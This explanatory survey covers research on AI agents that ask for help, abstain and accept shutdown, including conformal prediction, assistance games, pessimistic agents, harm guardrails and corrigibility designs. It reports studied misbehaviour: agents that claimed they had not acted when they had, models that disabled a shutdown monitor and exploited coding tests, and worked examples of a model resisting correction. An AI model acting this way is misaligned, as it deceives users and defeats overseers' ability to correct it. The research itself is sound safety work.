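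*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that has a robot ask a person for help when it is uncertain what to do. For example, a kitchen robot might be told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, that the right step is not on the list. The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option with a probability above a fixed threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

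The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 example scenarios in which they had labelled the right option. The robot will achieve at least the success rate its user chose in advance if new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, people answer its questions correctly, and it can carry out its plans.

The table gives results for two physical robots. One, with a target success rate of 75%, sorted food for a simulated person who liked healthy food and disliked sweets, when the language model had been told only some of these preferences. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method adds up the model's raw probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the sum reaches a threshold. Ren and colleagues chose the threshold so that both methods would make equally good plans.

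| Task and method | Right plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, raw probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, raw probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

With a threshold set this way, a system can make up for a bad uncertainty estimate by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options listed, whatever they were, 87% of the kitchen plans were still right, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

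The guarantee holds only on average. In the kitchen, KnowNo got the plan wrong 13% of the time and acted without asking 33% of the time. If all the wrong plans came from cases in which it did not ask, it was wrong in 39% of those cases. Ren and colleagues also calibrated the system separately for each setting, so they did not test whether a threshold would hold on unfamiliar tasks, where conformal guarantees tend to fail. The person in these trials corrects the robot only when it asks, and the robot does not ask when only one option is left on its list, even if that option is wrong.

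### Assistants that infer a goal while they work

Most early experiments with assistance games, in which a machine has to learn a person's goal, used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, but the assistant can't see the plan.

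The assistant uses a neural network to predict how likely each of ten block types is to belong at each position in the grid, and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, uses these predictions to compare possible moves. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so, leaving aside later consequences, placing a block raises the expected score only if the assistant is more than 50% sure of it.

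An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method that had no separate prediction of the goal learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. It was just as inactive when the person's intentions were obvious, so its inactivity was not evidence of caution.

On houses that were not in the training data, AssistanceZero built 27% of the structure, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method. It also reduced a simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house several times with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human helper 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate such an expert 1.7.

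The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and broke the others. Even with unfamiliar houses, it treated a person's intervention as information about what that person wanted, as the off-switch argument requires. But it could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. The game had no off switch, so the assistant never had to choose between finishing a house and letting someone stop it.

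Switching off the search after training made no difference to the results, because the network's trained responses were enough by then. An explicit estimate can therefore help to train behaviour that later works without explicit planning.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a robot can resolve all its uncertainty about the goal in one step. They test their method on a simple block-building task. Resolving uncertainty this quickly makes the robot an efficient helper, but in the off-switch game, a robot with no uncertainty left gains nothing by waiting for a human.

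### Weighing a question against acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps an explicit list of things the user might mean, which a language model proposes and scores by how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much an answer would improve its action. It asks the question when that improvement outweighs the downside of asking. The off-switch robot makes the same comparison between Δ and the downside of waiting.

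Suppose a user tells an assistant to clear out the old videos. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that she means only her screen recordings and a 30% chance that she means everything. The right result is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected value of 7 and asking first has a value of 9, so the assistant asks. If she could correct a wrong result afterwards, and doing so also subtracted 1, acting at once would have an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the assistant would act without asking. This second calculation doesn't apply if the deletion is permanent, because she couldn't get the videos back.

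In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous questions, REVOIR often answered without asking when the user could easily correct its answer. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

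REVOIR needed only a few examples in its prompt for each task, so its deference does not depend on training on similar cases. It relies on a language model to propose the interpretations, score them and judge the results. If the user's real meaning is not among those interpretations, REVOIR cannot estimate the value of asking about it. A language model also simulated the users in these tests, and real users may give less helpful answers.

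### Doubts that the final answer leaves out

Most language models have no such procedure and rely on behavior learned in training. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. Out of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 had already taken 43% of its actions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50%.

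*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models decline to give a definite answer when none is justified. The researchers gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with some defect, such as missing information, a false premise or no known answer. For example, a dog owner might state a dose per kilogram and ask how much medicine to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying it didn't know or pointing out what was missing, among other ways.

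Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally often. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but not how often they abstained, which sometimes fell further.

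The reasoning text often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it cannot. A better estimate would not be enough for such models, because they already fail to act on the one they have. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards for correct answers push models towards definite answers. A prompt listing when to abstain helped, though they doubt it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

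These models are now old. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, when more reasoning again led to fewer questions.

### Agents that act first

An agent that fails to abstain may take a wrong action, such as cancelling a flight, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing instruction, contradictory records or a broken tool. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

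| Model | Sound task right | Defective task right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Being able to complete a task did not make models better at holding back when the task was defective. A typical model was slightly less likely to succeed on the defective version of a task if it had succeeded on the sound version. When the defect appeared only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool's output had already shown the agent the defect. In 2.6% of runs on defective tasks, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not.

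The agents Liu and colleagues tested did not hold back more readily when their actions had lasting effects. An agent that compared possible gains and losses would have done so. The tested agents handled 58.5% of the defective tasks correctly when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% when it involved only a report. Three models tried to send a $5 million transfer that they should have questioned, and it failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

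All 17 models date from before mid-2026, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy on defective tasks rose from older to newer models by 13 percentage points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, it fell as accuracy on sound tasks rose.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that, under one kind of ambiguity, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. That is reasonable if the user learns of the ambiguity in time to reverse the action, but most agents mentioned it in no more than half of the cases in which they acted. In 63% of the runs in which one Qwen model irreversibly cancelled a booking or other item, its final message said that another item had also matched the request, by which time the user could not undo the cancellation.

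Forcing agents to pause can help them use what they have already detected. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The experiment returned agents to the moment before they confirmed an action, then either let them continue or first asked them whether to submit or stop. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

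The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but it had almost no effect when the agent had read the sign several steps earlier in an email. In one setting, agents that answered "stop" still went on to confirm the action in 14 of 66 cases. Because the pause comes at a fixed point whatever the agent's confidence, it does not depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, but the agent does have to remember the reason for caution.

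### Training agents to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, directly trained an agent to ask for oversight. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human overseer chooses whether to trust it or check its work. The overseer can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking.

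One experiment used Lavaland again, with a penalty of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and checking. Ignoring detours, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of entering lava exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The agent and overseer learned to avoid lava completely while using oversight on about 28% of steps, even though the overseer could only pick a random safe move. But they learned this by practising on the map with lava and receiving the penalties, whereas Rob, in the original Lavaland, avoided lava it had never encountered.

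In a larger experiment, one copy of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and another played the overseer. Their tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock and placing a financial trade with no amount specified. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 tasks and tested them on 30 others. On the test tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

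The habit therefore carried over to new tasks, but these came from the same collection as the training tasks and had the same structure, so the results do not show how the agent would handle a kind of risk that its training had left out. Overman and Bayati also point out that their approach to deference does not rely on uncertainty about what people want or try to learn the human's reward.

### From uncertainty to accepted shutdown

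No published trial appears to have tested whether uncertainty about a person's preferences makes a large model more likely to accept shutdown. Such a trial would vary only that uncertainty and measure how often the model accepts an order to stop. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises shutdown experiments on language models, but these recorded the models' stated preferences and behaviour, not their uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) measured whether agents accept shutdown and changes to their goals, but it varied the agents' goals rather than their uncertainty about those goals.

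A system like REVOIR would suit a first test because its list of interpretations is explicit. Researchers could give it a long or short list, let it begin a task, and have the user tell it to stop when the task was nearly finished. If uncertainty makes it defer, it should accept the order less often as the list gets shorter. If it stopped just as readily with a single interpretation, its obedience would have to come from something else, most likely a trained habit of following instructions.

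## Designs that rely less on the agent's own uncertainty

Some researchers look for designs in which a wrong uncertainty estimate does less damage, rather than trying to make the estimate accurate. A system can plan for a bad case that it thinks is unlikely, earn reward for deferring regardless of what it believes, or accept oversight because its developers cannot verify its values. All these designs still depend on something the system has to learn, but often not on a precise estimate of what its user wants.

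### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the plan whose worst result among those theories is best, instead of averaging over its theories. Suppose the assistant that tidies a drive has four theories about its user's old videos.

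| Theory | Probability | Value of deleting | Value of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. All are clutter | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B. She might miss one or two | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C. Some are the only copies of family films | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D. All are precious | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

On average, deleting is worth 0.82 and archiving 0.69, so an ordinary agent deletes. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps theories A, B and C, and it archives because the worst result of deleting is 0.1. It would still archive if theory C deserved a probability of 0.20 and the agent had underestimated this by a factor of four. But with β = 0.90, it keeps only A and B, so it deletes.

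A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent hands a decision to the mentor when it guesses that the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst-case value, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls towards zero.

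Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a gloomy theory in which the world behaves exactly as it really does until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. If w is the probability that the agent gives this theory at the start, then

Pr(the agent itself causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w

Until E happens, the gloomy theory makes the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence can favour the truth over it. If β is high enough, the theory stays in the set and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent then chooses another action or calls the mentor, even if the designers don't know what E is.

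The theorem holds only if the agent considers both the true theory and its gloomy twin. If w is zero, there is no guarantee. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the chance of causing E below 1%. An agent with a β that high takes nearly every theory seriously, so it will avoid many harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when its set of theories is very simple. A learned substitute could also lose the gloomy theory. Exact Bayesian updating preserves the relative probabilities of two theories that make the same predictions, but networks trained on the same data often give the same answers to questions that the data cannot settle.

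Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that does maximise its average reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows a reward of −L, where L is large. As it learns to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

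Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, this threshold is 0.1%. If the agent's estimate of p were a hundred times too low, the designer would need an L about a hundred times larger to get the same protection.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an unprecedented event before a mentor does, provided that

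L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L that the guarantee requires. A short program can recognise the first permanent deletion of a file. But a program that recognises the first deletion of a file this user would miss has to contain a lot of information about her, so the required L may be astronomically large. The proven upper limit on how often the agent will call a mentor for safety also rises in proportion to L.

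The agent is not computable, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### A separate judge of harm

A guardrail leaves the agent's planning alone and blocks actions that look too risky. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare judging that risk to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but we don't know which. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, for an average of 4.1%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action if it used the average, even though the risk is really 40% if the tenth member is right. It would block the action if it used the highest estimate instead.

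Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail uses only some of them. It ranks them by probability and keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Among the four theories about the videos, α = 0.1 keeps A and B, and α = 0.05 also keeps C. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. As long as it is kept, the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the real risk. Unlike most guarantees for learned estimates, this one holds even when the data change over time.

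Again, the true theory must be among the candidates. If it is missing and the data are independent draws from one source, probability concentrates on the theories that fit the data best, which can still be wrong about harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

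The agent in this test started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 90% guarantee required an α below 0.0001, and at values that low the guardrail blocked nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. Another is that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a learned estimate of harm, as language models do with reward models.

The later programme, Scientist AI, builds a whole system around such a judge. It began with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives its formal safety argument. The core of the system is a network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no goals.

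1. Before training, a program rewrites the source material to separate claims from facts. If a user writes in an email that she never watches her old videos, the data record that she wrote this. Whether she watches them remains an open question for the Predictor.
2. Training fits the Predictor to this fixed dataset and never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions.
3. Separate code proposes actions. A guardrail withholds an action if the Predictor estimates that it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with abstaining.

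The safety argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated errors are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about this research, Bengio argued that people can trust such a system when it is highly confident.

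The 2026 paper claims less, because it measures safety against what the data support rather than the truth, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A Predictor with too little data about a user could therefore be honest and have no hidden goals, yet still be confidently wrong about her. The paper also specifies what the rewriting program should achieve but doesn't provide one. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

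### Making deference a goal in itself

A system that waits because waiting earns it more than anything else could has no need to doubt its view of the user. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off;
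- switch access, which falls if an action changes the estimated chance that the off switch works;
- truthfulness, which is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise;
- low impact, which falls if an action closes off other options;
- success at the ordinary task.

If the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1, an agent that acts without waiting loses 86 points on deference. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points on truthfulness, low impact and the task together. It therefore waits even if it is certain that the action is right and that the human will wrongly stop it.

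Nayebi proves that with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is always to wait, leave the switch working, send only true messages and then do the task as well as possible. The result holds whatever each side knows, so it avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found with private information. It also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent with nothing left to learn still earns points for waiting.

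An agent that waits every time has the drawback of Freedman and Gleave's household robot, which asks before picking up each mug. And waiting protects the human only if she uses the opportunity to stop the agent. Nayebi's proof that she benefits assumes that she does so whenever her own information suggests the action is worse than shutdown.

The agent must also learn whether its switch works, because it calculates the switch score from its own beliefs. Suppose that moving a certain folder would break the stop button, but the assistant is sure it would not, so it expects no loss of switch access. If the user doesn't know the move would break the button either and approves it, the button stops working. Here the assistant is overconfident about a fact instead of a preference, which is an improvement because engineers can test a stop button more easily than a model of someone's wishes.

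Nayebi also considers an agent that learns all five scores imperfectly. The upper bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the largest error in its total score in any situation. With the weights above and perfect planning, an error of 0.01 allows a failure chance of up to 9%, and an error of 0.11 leaves no guarantee. A designer could widen the gaps between the weights, but heavier weights also magnify errors in the scores they multiply. Average accuracy in testing does not limit the largest error, which probably occurs on an unfamiliar input. Nayebi accepts that data coverage and generalisation are unsolved problems.

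In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson starts from almost any goal and changes when and for what the agent is rewarded. The method has three steps:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update to its goal, including an order to shut down.
2. A part of the network called the critic predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward at once, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. It gives no weight to later rewards.

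Suppose a robot can go straight to its target and risk being ordered to shut down on the way, or take a detour to disable the shutdown signal.

| Route | Original value if it refuses shutdown | Original value if it accepts | New reward if it refuses | New reward if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable the signal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

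Under the original goal, the robot goes straight and refuses to shut down, or makes the detour if it cannot refuse. Under the new goal, it goes straight and accepts the order. Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests one. The theorem assumes that blocking updates by other means always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it would have no reason not to block them.

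The critic has to predict accurately what happens when the agent refuses updates, which a well-trained agent seldom does. If the critic learns mostly from runs in which shutdown orders took effect, it may predict 5 for the straight route instead of 10, and the agent will again choose the detour. Hudson suggests having the agent's acceptance take effect only some of the time during training, so that the critic learns from both outcomes.

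Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning this. Without the new goal, models that were told they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. With the new goal, they did so 1% of the time, but they still exploited the tests 92% of the time. The change made them accept correction without giving them the right aims, and Hudson warns that an agent can do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

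Overman and Bayati, who trained an agent to ask for checks in the Oversight Game, also prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in a given situation, the human does not lose by it. This requires that their incentives share a common component, in a precise mathematical sense, and that the human not benefit merely from being asked more often. Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions. With that shared reward, Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of playing exists, one safe way uses the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce it further without giving up safety.

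The designer does not need to know the agent's original reward, but has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. The agent then has to learn which actions those are. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being unsafe, but the agent has learned to estimate it at 0.1%. With the Lavaland penalties, the agent expects to lose only 0.05 by acting alone, compared with 0.2 for asking and checking, so it acts without asking and loses 2.5 on average. Overconfidence about risk therefore produces the same failure as overconfidence about preferences.

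### Doubt on the developers' side

These designs specify what an agent maximises, but developers of large language models shape behaviour less directly, through training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* summarises being "broadly safe" as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), oversight comes before all other considerations, even when the system believes that it is acting ethically. The reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being able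 to tell.

This argument relies on the developers' uncertainty rather than the model's. Suppose they train 100 models that pass the same tests, but five have flawed values that the tests missed. Every model is 99.9% confident that its own values are sound. Each then receives a correction it disagrees with. If the model is sound, the correction is a mistake, and accepting it causes a loss of 1. If the model is flawed, resisting the correction causes a loss of 100.

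| Rule | Loss from 95 sound models | Loss from 5 flawed models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept correction | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| All act on their own judgement | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The developers should want every model to accept correction, and their calculation does not use the models' 99.9% confidence. A model that used its own figure would calculate an expected loss of 0.999 from accepting correction and 0.1 from resisting, so it would resist. A model's claim to know that it is one of the 95 would not help the developers tell the models apart, because the five flawed models would make the same claim with the same confidence.

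The developers' estimate still matters, but it can be rough, because with these losses accepting correction is the better rule whenever more than about 1% of the models are flawed. Developers can also base their estimate on evidence from outside the model, such as how often earlier models had faults that tests missed.

Training has to make models willing to accept correction, particularly those with flawed values. Suppose 5% of models have flawed values. If training fails to instil this willingness in 1% of models, regardless of their values, then 0.05% of models are both flawed and resistant to correction. If whatever corrupts a model's values also removes the willingness half the time, 2.5% are both, fifty times as many. The second case is worrying because the same training process produces both traits. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour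 in existing models, including resistance to shutdown.

The willingness must also hold in situations unlike those in training, and it must withstand the model's own reasoning. The constitution gives Claude reasons as well as orders. A model that understands the reasons may apply them sensibly to new cases, but it may also reason its way to an exception. The word "appropriate" also requires the model to judge which overseers and instructions are legitimate. If it is confidently wrong, it can resist a legitimate correction while believing that it is following the rule.

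No theorem backs this approach. Nayebi objects that Constitutional AI, a training method that uses written principles, merges all its norms into one learned score. Nothing then guarantees that the model will put obeying the off switch ahead of succeeding at the task when the two conflict. However, developers can apply the approach to the large models they already train.

### One confident mistake under each design

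Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that 400 old videos are clutter, but its user wants to keep them. Deletion is permanent, and she will press stop if she sees the notice in time.

| Design | Does it wait before deleting? | Does it accept the stop order? | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Only if the theory that she wants the videos stays in its set | The design has no separate rule for this | The weight it gives to the truth |
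| Ranked safety values | Yes | Yes | Its belief that the switch works |
| Corrigibility transformation | No | Yes | The critic's prediction of what would happen without updates |
| Oversight game | Only if it has learned that the deletion is risky | Only if it has asked | The list of unsafe actions and its estimate of risk |
| Training on the constitution | Not necessarily | Yes, if the training worked | The trained willingness to accept correction |

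The pessimistic agent is the most sensitive to the assistant's confidence. With β = 0.99, it drops the theory that she wants the videos, so it deletes them. With β = 0.9995, it keeps that theory and looks for a safer plan, but it would drop the theory if its confidence rose to 99.99%. If nobody has ever permanently deleted a file on this drive, a theory that the first deletion would turn out badly may still protect the videos, but only until a mentor permanently deletes a file.

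The assistant's confidence about the videos doesn't affect whether it waits under the ranked values or accepts a stop order under the transformed goal. It also shouldn't affect an assistant that has fully absorbed the constitution's rule on oversight. But these designs rely on the user to notice the mistake. If she is away from her desk, the assistant with the transformed goal deletes the videos before she can order it to stop, and the one trained on the constitution may do so too. A pessimistic agent that still considers the right theory protects the videos whether or not she is watching.

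A developer could combine the designs, using pessimism for permanent actions and, for stop orders, a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The combination would fail only if both parts failed. However, a network that learned both parts from the same data might make related mistakes in each. For example, it might treat a film editor's drive as an ordinary one and also misjudge which actions on it are permanent.
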